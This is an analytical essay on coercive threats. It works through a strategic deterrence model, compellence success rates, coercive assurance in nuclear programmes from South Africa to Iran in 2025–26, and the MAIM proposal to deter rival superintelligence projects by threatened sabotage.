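A logit should be less misleading for most real crises than it was in this simulation. About half of the simulated challengers preferred a war to seeing the defender give way, so a firmer defender attracted as many challengers as it deterred. Real challengers usually want to get what they want without a war, which makes a logit more likely to give the right direction for the effect.

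*In Defense of Comparative Statics* (Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn, 2007) proposed a method meant to be simpler, deriving predictions from the game first and then testing them with one of three estimators. Signorino (2007) replied that it is no simpler. For forecasting, the full model has the advantage of giving separate probabilities for an attack and for a war.

### The two formulas

The chance that the defender fights is

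p = Φ( [U_D(war) − U_D(giving way)] / √2 )

and the chance that the challenger attacks is

Φ( [p × U_C(war) + (1 − p) × U_C(defender gives way) − U_C(status quo)] / √(p² + (1 − p)² + 1) )

The subscripts D and C stand for defender and challenger. Φ is the probit curve, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, 1 into 84 per cent and 2 into 98 per cent. The square roots measure the spread of the private, random parts of the utilities. Each part has a variance of 1, so the difference in utility between two outcomes has a variance of 2.

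The chance of war is the chance of an attack multiplied by p. Deterrence succeeds whenever the challenger doesn't attack. Signorino and Tarar set the defender's utility for giving way at 0 and build the other four utilities from these coefficients:

| Factor | Defender: war | Challenger: war | Challenger: status quo | Challenger: defender gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −10.98 | | −5.04 | 13.46 |
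| Defender has nuclear weapons | 6.65 | −9.18 | | |
| Immediate balance | 5.49 | −12.57 | | |
| Short-term balance | 4.17 | −6.23 | | |
| Long-term balance | | 3.37 | | |
| Alliance with protégé | 13.46 | 12.68 | | |
| Arms transfers | −1.76 | −0.86 | | |
| Trade | 4.86 | | | |
| Last crisis a stalemate | 8.43 | | | |
| Democratic defender | 5.94 | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | | | 17.33 | |
| Firm-but-flexible | | | 6.61 | |
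| Democratic challenger | | | 15.82 | |
| Years since 1885 | | | −0.35 | |

The arms transfer variable measures the defender's share of the protégé's arms imports on a scale from 1 to 10. The trade variable measures the protégé's share of the defender's trade on a scale from 0 to 10.

### A worked case

In what Signorino and Tarar call the "low" case, the defender is somewhat weaker than the challenger. All three balances are 0.75, arms transfers and trade both score 2, and the year is 52, or 1937. None of the yes-or-no factors applies, so there is no alliance, for example, and neither side is a democracy. The defender's value for war is

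−10.98 + 5.49 × 0.75 + 4.17 × 0.75 − 1.76 × 2 + 4.86 × 2 ≈ 2.47

Dividing by √2 gives 1.74, and Φ(1.74) is about 0.96. The defender will almost certainly fight.

For the challenger, war is worth

(−12.57 − 6.23 + 3.37) × 0.75 − 0.86 × 2 ≈ −13.29

and the status quo is worth −5.04 − 0.35 × 52 = −23.24. With a 96 per cent chance of war and a 4 per cent chance of an easy win worth 13.46, an attack is worth about −12.2. That beats the status quo by 11. Dividing by the square root, about 1.39, gives a score of about 8, so an attack is practically certain. The challenger expects a war and prefers it to leaving things as they are.

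The next table adds one factor at a time to this case. The last column gives the chance of success that Signorino and Tarar report.

| Low case | Defender fights | Challenger attacks | War | Deterrence succeeds | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 96% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| With nuclear weapons | 100% | 71% | 71% | 29% | 24% |
| With firm-but-flexible diplomacy | 96% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
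| With tit-for-tat | 96% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Nuclear weapons make the defender certain to fight and lower the challenger's value for war to −22.47, which is still slightly above its value for the status quo. The gap between 29 and 24 per cent comes from rounding, mainly in the coefficient for the year, because the calculation multiplies any error in it by 52.

Tit-for-tat raises the challenger's value for the status quo to −5.91, about 6 higher than its value for attacking. Firm-but-flexible diplomacy raises it only to −16.63, and the challenger still attacks. In Fearon's equation, however, the two policies help about equally. The two models use the same crises but give different results, which is a reason not to rank the policies on this evidence.

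### How a stronger defender can make war more likely

A very weak defender usually gives way when attacked, so no war follows. Signorino and Tarar's "minimal" case is an example, with all three balances at 0.5 and both arms transfers and trade at 1. The table shows what the published coefficients imply if the defender in this case sends more and more troops to the scene and nothing else changes.

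| Immediate balance | Defender fights | Challenger attacks | War | Defender gives way | Deterrence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 100% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 77% | 100% | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.75 | 100% | 26% | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Tripling the local forces raises the risk of war from 2 to 95 per cent and hardly deters anyone, because the reinforcements make the defender willing to fight well before they are large enough to deter the challenger. The risk of war begins to fall only when the force ratio exceeds about 1.5.

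A weak defender still has reason to build up its forces, since at 0.5 the protégé almost certainly falls without help. But a government whose main aim is to avoid war should ask whether it can send enough troops to get past the dangerous range. If it can only reach parity, it may turn a likely surrender into a fairly likely war.

The number of troops a defender needs depends on the other factors in the crisis. In the minimal case, Signorino and Tarar find that deterrence becomes very likely when the defender has almost twice the challenger's forces at the scene (the immediate balance) or more than three times its short-term forces (the short-term balance). In their "moderate" case, with all three balances at 1.25 and both arms transfers and trade at 6, the defender needs only slightly more troops than the challenger at the scene, or about 1.5 times its short-term forces. An advantage in troops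 on the spot generally deters more than the same advantage in reserves.

Other factors can also embolden a weak defender without deterring the challenger. In the minimal case, giving the defender nuclear weapons raises the risk of war from 2 to 99 per cent, and making it a democracy raises the risk to 98 per cent. Signorino and Tarar suggest that democratic leaders face greater political penalties at home for backing down, or that democracies are more loyal to their protégés.

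Democratic challengers, however, are more likely to back off than authoritarian ones, even though audience costs should make it harder for them to retreat. Signorino and Tarar explain this by arguing that voters also punish leaders for aggression. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

### Alliances and long-term strength

The unexpected signs for alliances and long-term strength strongly affect the forecast. In the moderate case, deterrence succeeds 76 per cent of the time without an alliance and almost never with one. Raising the long-term balance in that case from 1.25 to 2, close to the average in the data, increases the calculated chance of an attack from 20 to 82 per cent.

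If selection explains the alliance result, the coefficient is a proxy for the unusual determination of challengers who threaten allied states. An analyst with direct evidence of this challenger's determination should rely on that evidence instead of the coefficient.

### Manchukuo, 1937 and 1938

Signorino and Tarar tried the model on two crises over Manchukuo, the Japanese puppet state in north-east China. In June 1937 Soviet forces seized islands in a branch of the Amur River. Japan sent divisions to match them, and the Soviet forces withdrew. In July 1938 Soviet troops occupied Changkufeng, a hill on the disputed border. Japan, by then at war in China, committed about 10,000 troops against 20,000 Soviet troops, and the two sides fought.

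The immediate balance fell from 1 in 1937 to 0.5 in 1938, and the short-term balance fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Signorino and Tarar report that the other variables were virtually the same. They re-estimated the model without these two crises and then used it to predict them. It predicted near-certain success for deterrence in 1937 and a 97 per cent chance of war in 1938. It also implied that Japan would probably have deterred the Soviet Union in 1938 if it had matched Soviet troops again.

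The historian Martin Blumenson likewise thought that the Soviet Union was unready for a full war and would have backed down if Japan had committed more. But he also suspected that Moscow acted when it did because Japan was tied down in China. If so, the war in China reduced both the forces Japan could send and its willingness to risk a wider conflict, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects. Tit-for-tat also hardly differs between the two years, which is odd because Japan matched the Soviet forces in one and sent half as many in the other.

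Leaving the two crises out makes this a better test than checking the model against the data used to fit it. But the test is not fully independent, because Signorino and Tarar chose their variables using all 58 cases.

### Berlin, 1948

Western forces were far weaker at Berlin, with an immediate balance of 0.1 and a short-term balance of 0.34. When Signorino and Tarar estimate their model without this crisis, it still predicts near-certain success there. If they also remove American nuclear weapons, the predicted chance of success drops almost to zero, and the United States would give up the city. Without those weapons, it would have needed slightly more than parity at the scene or just over a 3-to-2 advantage in short-term forces.

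The historian John Lewis Gaddis and the political scientist Richard Betts are less sure what effect the bomb had, because American nuclear threats were vague. Gaddis adds that the B-29 bombers the United States sent to Europe could not carry nuclear weapons, but he also speculates that the United States might not have attempted the Berlin airlift if it had had no nuclear weapons.

The model cannot determine the bomb's effect at Berlin because its estimate is based on other crises, in which it cannot separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of major-power status.

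### How far to trust the estimates

The model is right in 93 per cent of cases, while always predicting success would be right in 59 per cent. But nine of its 21 coefficients describe the defender's value for war, although the defender had to choose between fighting and giving way in only 24 cases. Signorino and Tarar also dropped variables that were not statistically significant, which makes the remaining ones look more reliable than they are.

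Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino (2023) re-examined the model in *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*. They looked for a problem called separation, which arises when some combination of variables predicts an outcome perfectly. Suppose every defender above a certain score fought and every one below it gave way. A steeper curve would then always fit better, so the best coefficient would be infinite, and the software would stop at some large number.

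They found separation in four of their five checks. For example, the published coefficient for an alliance's effect on the defender is 13.46, but values above 20 fit the data better.

They corrected for this by penalizing large coefficients. The coefficient on tit-for-tat fell from 17.33 to 2.47, and the one for the effect of the immediate balance on the challenger's value for war shrank from −12.57 to −1.43. Apart from a constant, only tit-for-tat and the effect of nuclear weapons on the defender's willingness to fight remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The next table repeats the minimal case with both sets of coefficients.

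| Immediate balance | War, published | War, corrected | Success, published | Success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 42% | 0% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 56% | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 91% |

The risk of war still rises before it falls, but far more gradually, and a two-to-one advantage no longer guarantees success. The published thresholds are therefore much too sharp to guide a decision about how many troops to send. The rise and fall also comes partly from the model's structure, which can produce this pattern whenever extra forces both embolden the defender and discourage the challenger. The pattern is a sound reason to worry about halfway measures, but the data provide little evidence of where the risk peaks.

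The correction also changes which factors look most useful. In the low case, the published coefficients give a 100 per cent chance of success with tit-for-tat and about 29 per cent with nuclear weapons, while the corrected coefficients give about 60 per cent with either.

Even the corrected probabilities are rough. Crisman-Cox and colleagues warn that a method that improves the coefficients can sometimes make the predicted probabilities worse. In their *Supplementary Materials* (2022), they also test their methods on simulated outcomes for the 58 crises. They built into the simulations an effect of nuclear weapons that made defenders more willing to fight, but even the best methods detected it in only a quarter of the trials. When alliances had no effect on the defender, the original method still found an effect in 8 per cent of trials, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

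The data omit challengers who never made a threat, and no correction can add them. Signorino and Tarar say that estimating the whole sequence would take many more cases. The model's probabilities therefore apply only once a crisis has begun. An analyst should calculate them with both sets of coefficients and report the range. For the weak defender that achieves a two-to-one local advantage, the chance of success ranges from a third to near certainty.

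## Comparing threats to stop a weapons programme

The success rates so far are for threats a defender makes to deter a challenger from attacking. A threatening state practises compellence when it demands that a target government halt work it has already begun, whether on a bomb or an AI project. The closest precedents for threats against an AI project are threats against nuclear weapons programmes.

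### Why stopping is thought harder than not starting

Sechser lists several explanations from earlier work. Schelling thought that others are less likely to believe a state that has to make the first move. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a demand invites more demands, whereas obeying a deterrent threat does not. Robert Art pointed to the humiliation of visibly changing course. Psychologists have also found that losing something bothers people more than gaining it pleases them, so a government may take greater risks to keep a programme than to start one.

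Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in what the target has to trust. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), following Schelling, point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a deterring state backs up its promise of restraint simply by leaving its rival alone. A target that complies with a compellent demand has to give something up before it learns whether the threatening state will stop there. This is a serious problem with a nuclear programme, because a state that has surrendered its uranium may need years to replace it, while the other side can renew its threat at any time.

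### The record since 1918

Sechser's data contain 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened force if it refused. A threat counts as a success in the rates below only if the target met the main substance of the demand without the threatening state imposing it by force. Targets did so in 87 cases, or 41 per cent.

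| Group of threats | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1918–2001 | 210 | 87 | 41% |
| Threatening state spent more on its military | 163 | 59 | 36% |
| Threatening state spent less | 47 | 28 | 60% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 | 46% |
| Threatening state mobilized or staged a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50% |
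| No show of force | 48 | 6 | 13% |

Threats from stronger states succeeded less often, the opposite of what Huth found for deterrence. This does not show that military strength weakens a threat, because a strong state can demand more, and a target that would obviously lose a war may give way before anyone threatens it, which leaves the stubborn targets in the data. The nuclear comparison also rests on only six successes, and Sechser thinks only one of them, the Soviet threat to France over Suez in 1956, could plausibly have involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

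The largest gap is between threats made with a show of force and those made without one: the first group had seven times the odds of success. Some of that gap probably reflects how serious the threatening states were, since a government that cares little about its demand is less likely to move troops. But the gap also fits Post and Sechser's finding that mobilization helps compellent threats succeed.

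Other studies report even lower rates. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, collects four of them, and they measure different things.

- The 18 per cent comes from Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's *Force without War* (1978), which examined American use of the armed forces for political ends.
- The 29 per cent comes from Alexander George and William Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), a set of case studies in which two of seven American attempts succeeded.
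- The 31 per cent comes from Art's closing chapter in a 2003 volume edited with Patrick Cronin. Cebul and colleagues describe that volume as covering 15 prominent American cases without one complete success, so the 31 per cent presumably includes partial successes.
- The 36 per cent is Sechser's figure for states that outspent their targets, from the second row of the table. It covers all countries, not just the United States.

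The four figures therefore do not independently confirm that threats usually fail. With two successes in seven cases, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 4 to 71 per cent. The American studies also concentrate on prominent confrontations, so they are more likely to miss threats that work quickly and quietly.

American threats also seem to have become less successful. According to War on the Rocks' *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, targets gave in to American compellent threats in 55 per cent of Cold War crises but only 25 per cent of crises since, even though the United States always carried out its threats. If so, doubts about whether Washington would act can't explain the decline. The demands may have become larger, or the remaining opponents more determined. A country without a superpower rival may also find it harder to convince targets that it will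 stop once they comply.

### Why 41 and 59 per cent are not comparable

Compellence appears to be harder than deterrence, though Sechser treats the comparison as tentative, with good reason. Immediate deterrence succeeded in 59 per cent of Huth and Russett's crises, 17 percentage points more often than compellent threats did (with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 32 points). Danilovic puts the success rate for deterrence between great powers at 50 per cent.

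Most importantly, a deterrent threat can appear to succeed against a challenger that never meant to attack. Compellence is much less likely to produce a false success, because the target has to do something visible, and few states demand what their target already planned to give up. If only half of the deterrence successes were real, as in the earlier calculation, the success rates for deterrence and compellence would both be 41 per cent.

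The scoring also favours deterrence. Huth and Russett could count a threat as a success despite some fighting, as in Jordan in 1970, whereas Sechser counted partial compliance as failure in his 41 per cent success rate. He also included threats that may have been insincere, such as demands that a government hoped its target would reject, giving it a pretext for war. This was reasonable, since leaders at the time can't use hindsight to tell which threats are sincere, but including insincere threats lowers the success rate without showing that sincere ones fail.

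The two datasets also cover different sets of states. A defender usually has to respond to a challenge that another state has chosen, while a state making a demand chooses both the demand and its target. Minor powers were the targets in 85 per cent of Sechser's pairs of states. In the deterrence data, threats against minor powers were mostly responses to probes, and nearly all these threats worked. Nobody has matched the two datasets for the kinds of states involved, their demands and their resolve.

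An earlier study by Walter Petersen (1986) did collect both deterrent and compellent threats, and found that deterrent threats succeed more often. But it exaggerated the failure rate of compellent threats by counting every war as a failed one. For example, it counted Egypt and Syria as having failed to compel Israel in 1973, although they attacked by surprise and had made no demand.

On balance, the evidence suggests that compellence is harder than deterrence, but not by how much. For a demand to stop a programme, 41 per cent is a better starting estimate of the chance of success than 59, and a major power facing a weaker target has reason to start nearer 36. Neither the 41 nor the 36 per cent figure is specific to weapons programmes, and more than half of Sechser's threats included a demand for territory.

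A dispute can also move from deterrence to compellence and back, depending on the stage the programme has reached. Under Sechser's rules, a demand not to start enriching uranium is deterrent because it requires no material change, while a demand to stop enriching is compellent. A threat to bomb again if the target rebuilds after an attack would also be deterrent.

### The promise that has to accompany the threat

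Coercive assurance is a believable promise that the threatened punishment will not follow if the target complies. A small extension of the earlier decision rule shows why it matters. Let V be what the programme is worth to the target, p the chance of punishment if it refuses, a the chance of punishment even if it complies, and H the harm from punishment. Refusing is worth V − pH and complying is worth −aH, so the target complies if

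(p − a) × H > V

A threat therefore works through the difference between the two probabilities. The figures below are invented, with V set at 40.

| Situation | p | a | H | (p − a) × H | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful threat, firm promise | 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 30 | Refuses |
| Believable threat, fairly firm promise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | Complies |
| Military build-up that also suggests regime change | 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | Refuses |
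| The same build-up with a much heavier punishment | 0.95 | 0.6 | 200 | 70 | Complies |
| Punishment certain either way | 1 | 1 | Any | 0 | Refuses |

The threat in the third row is more credible than the one in the second, but less effective. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, because what a government does to make its threat credible can lead the target to disbelieve its promise of relief. The fourth row shows that a target may still comply when the assurance is poor if the punishment is severe enough. In the last row, no punishment is severe enough to make the target comply, because complying would do nothing to avoid it.

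The rule ignores the danger that giving up the programme would leave the target defenceless, in which case a later attack could do far more harm than an attack now. If it were four times as harmful, the target in the second row would also refuse, even with only a 10 per cent chance that the promise is false.

Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The threatening state may have tied several demands to the same punishment, so that meeting one doesn't remove the threat. Somebody else, such as an ally or a legislature, may be able to punish the target whatever the threatening government promises. And a concession may reveal misconduct that the threatening state didn't know about, prompting new demands. The threatening state can address these problems by separating its demands, controlling others who might punish the target, and showing the target how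 much it already knows.

Cebul and colleagues emphasize military power instead. A stronger state is more likely to carry out its threat because it expects to win, but for the same reason it is more likely to return with another demand. Their theory does not predict which effect is larger. They argue that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping to its bargains when it could demand more.

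In a 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more concessions. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable but its promise of restraint less so. They found the promise more believable when China had kept the earlier bargain. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

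The random assignment makes this good evidence about how people draw such conclusions. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the respondents had no programme to lose and no risk of being overthrown. The researchers reply that ordinary people probably think less than leaders do about an opponent's later moves, which would make assurance matter more to leaders. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

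### Four nuclear programmes under pressure

States have threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons at least 21 times, by Pauly's count. Pauly examined four of the targets closely, using sources including government archives, interviews and, for Iraq, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders believed that a nuclear concession would bring no relief from sanctions, because other governments also demanded an end to apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress then passed broad sanctions over apartheid. South Africa's refusal fits the assurance argument. It later dismantled its weapons to keep them from a Black-majority government, so its disarmament is not a success for coercion.

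After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and let inspectors in, but it admitted only what it thought they already knew. During the 1990s, Saddam came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever he did. He told his advisers that the choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Foreign minister Tariq Aziz had complained to inspectors that Iraq might carry out 70 per cent of their demands and be treated as if it had done nothing. In terms of the rule, the chance of punishment for defiance (p) was high, but the chance of punishment despite compliance (a) was nearly as high.

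Libya is the clearest success. Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his programme in December 2003, months after the United States invaded Iraq and days after American forces captured Saddam Hussein. Pauly found that Qaddafi reacted to those events by asking for more assurances, because he suspected that Britain and the United States would disarm him and then attack. Fear may therefore explain the agreement less well than the timing suggests. The two governments kept Israel out of the talks. They also showed Libya some of what they had learned from inside A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology, so Qaddafi could see that confessing would reveal little new.

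The threat still mattered. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, accepts that the invasion of Iraq had made Qaddafi more willing to take the risk. The promise also proved less reliable than it had seemed. In 2011 British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and any later target could see that disarming had not kept him in power.

Iran provides evidence both for and against relying on threats alone. In 2003 it scaled back its weapons work under the threat created by the invasion of Iraq, although no one had tried to reassure it. This severe threat succeeded only partly, because the programme moved into more secretive and deniable work. Iran accepted verifiable limits only in 2015, when an Israeli attack looked less likely than it had a few years earlier. A theory based only on threats would have predicted less compliance. By then the Obama administration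 had separated the nuclear issue from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and had arranged legislation to limit how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief.

These cases are better evidence of what the targets worried about than of how often assurance decides the outcome. Four countries are too few to estimate a rate, and much of the pressure on them was economic. A leader who wants to keep a programme also has a reason to complain that the other side can't be trusted, so the Iraqi recordings are valuable because they capture Saddam talking to his own advisers. Pauly also grants that dropping a demand for regime change can help even when it doesn't make the promise more believable, because a smaller demand is easier to accept.

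The Cuban missile crisis suggests that the argument extends beyond nuclear programmes. President Kennedy threatened to invade Cuba, secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, and promised not to invade if the Soviet missiles left. According to historians who worked in the Russian archives, Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept the non-invasion promise even without the removal of the missiles from Turkey. The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 failed, and Japan went to war. In Pauly's account, Japan had offered concessions that summer and autumn, but Roosevelt answered with further conditions, and leaders in Tokyo decided that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains Japan's decision to fight.

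### When states attack instead

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when governments go beyond threats. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when they had fought the other country before, when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart, and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps found much less evidence that military superiority leads states to attack.

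A history of violence and sharply opposed interests make an attack more likely, so they make the threat of one easier to believe. They also give the target reason to doubt that giving up the programme would satisfy the attacker. The states whose threats are most credible may therefore find it hardest to convince a target that they won't attack if it complies.

Whether an attack delays a programme depends on how the target responds. Suppose a programme has two years of work left and a strike destroys two years' worth of completed work. If the target continues at the same pace, it finishes two years late. If it doubles its pace in response, it finishes the four years of work in two, so the strike causes no delay.

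Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack led Saddam to start a secret and much more determined effort to build a nuclear weapon. American bombing in 1991 missed much of that effort, which inspectors then uncovered and dismantled. In Syria, by contrast, Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007 and the government is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria's programme depended on one vulnerable building and outside help, and a civil war began four years later. The two results differ so much that they give little basis for estimating how long a strike delays a programme on average, but both cases suggest that strikes work best against programmes with few sites and that inspections afterwards matter a great deal.

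### Iran, 2025–26

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement in 2018, although Iran had been complying with it, and restored American sanctions. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. In the spring of 2025 Trump reopened talks, threatened to bomb Iran if it did not make a deal, and gave it about two months to agree. According to Sechser, most compellent threats carry no explicit deadline.

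Talks began on 12 April. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round was due, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the remaining plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started.

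A leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon said one to two years. Nobody could check either estimate, because Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites.

The United States renewed the threat in early 2026 with its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. Negotiations resumed on 6 February, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were among the targets. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that allowed 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear programme and sanctions. Fighting broke out again in July, and the 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves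 negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) concludes that the war "did not destroy Iran's nuclear program". In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to keep uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Reuters reports that the agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and that Iran had still not let inspectors see it.

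How far this counts as a failure of credible threats depends on how likely Iran's leaders thought an attack was. Before June 2025 they may have thought it unlikely while talks were still scheduled, in which case the threat failed because they doubted it. February 2026 is a better test of a credible threat, because the United States and Israel had bombed Iran eight months earlier and had a large force in place. It is hard to see how Iranian leaders could have thought an attack very unlikely by then, yet they still did not accept American terms.

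Iran had all three of Pauly's reasons to expect punishment even if it complied. The United States also objected to Iran's missiles and its killing of protesters, so a nuclear concession might not have been enough. Israel could attack on its own. If Iran had accounted honestly for its uranium, both opponents would have known where to strike. The United States had already left one agreement that Iran was observing, and Iran had come under attack during negotiations. Xinhua reports that in early December 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran did not trust the United States and wanted it to meet seven demands or take steps to build confidence.

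That is consistent with the assurance argument but doesn't prove it, because Araghchi would have reason to say the same if Iran valued the programme more than it feared another war. Iran's private deliberations, unlike Saddam's, are not available, and nobody knows whether a firmer American promise would have produced a deal. The attackers may also have stopped waiting for compliance, in which case the war is better evidence about force than about threats. Sechser's data record separately whether the target complied and whether the threatening state imposed its demand.

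By late 2026 the threat had probably weakened. Trump said he would bomb Iran again if necessary, but Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, and the Arms Control Association thought further escalation unlikely. A threat to strike if Iran rebuilds its enrichment plants would now be partly deterrent, which should make it easier to obey. But without inspections, Iran can't prove that it is obeying and the United States can't reliably tell.

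## Judging threats to attack a rival's AI development

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known proposal for restraining AI development by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone might dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one might destroy them, so rivals would have reason to sabotage the project first. If every government expects such sabotage, none should attempt such a project.

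Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against developers' offices, devices and communications.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

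They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect a large project by burying it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

They think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, but that governments have to work to keep it stable. They want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres away from cities, accept inspections and agree not to fortify AI sites. The last idea follows the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. They intend the standoff to last some years, until governments can better verify what their rivals are doing.

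### The threat to attack and the threat to retaliate

A dispute over an AI project would involve two threats. One state warns that it will attack the project unless work stops, and the state running the project warns that it will retaliate if attacked. The historical evidence applies differently to each threat.

If the work is already under way, the first threat is compellence, and Sechser's 41 per cent success rate is the nearest base rate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest forbidding an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help. But developers are automating their research gradually, so the two governments could disagree about whether a recursion has begun.

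The second threat looks much more like the ones in Huth and Russett's 58 crises. The threatening state is now the challenger, because it proposes to attack, and the target is the defender. Most of the factors that the crisis research found to help defenders would therefore help the government running the AI project. That government would also be defending its own territory rather than a protégé's.

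Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think such retaliation could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that most governments see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, which would make retaliation easier to justify.

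Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM is a threat of preemption, so a state does not have to survive a first strike to carry it out. They also expect attitudes to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. The first point is right, but the target could still retaliate after the attack. A threat to sabotage a nuclear power's AI project is therefore believable only to the extent that the target seems unlikely to retaliate.

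Small attacks are the most likely exception. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses them in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run would hardly be credible, and the target may not know who corrupted it. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter the attacker either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own weaker project in exchange for damage to the leader's. The target's threat is therefore more likely to deter a missile strike than covert sabotage.

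### Seeing the project and drawing a line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of these conditions concern the line that the target must not cross. The target must be unable to get the dangerous capability without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to detect when the target crosses it, and both must understand where it is.

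An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. It comes so late that little time may remain to respond. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government knows less than the developers do. Its rival can also move forward in steps too small to justify an attack.

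Data centres and chip purchases are visible, but they are an unreliable guide to progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors and attributed this to better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images.

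Intelligence agencies could miss a dangerous project or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project has reached the dangerous stage, and that agencies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm would then be right only about a third of the time, because harmless projects are much more common. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, while one that waited for certainty might act too late. Arnold worries that each side would know the other faced this choice and would feel pressure to strike first.

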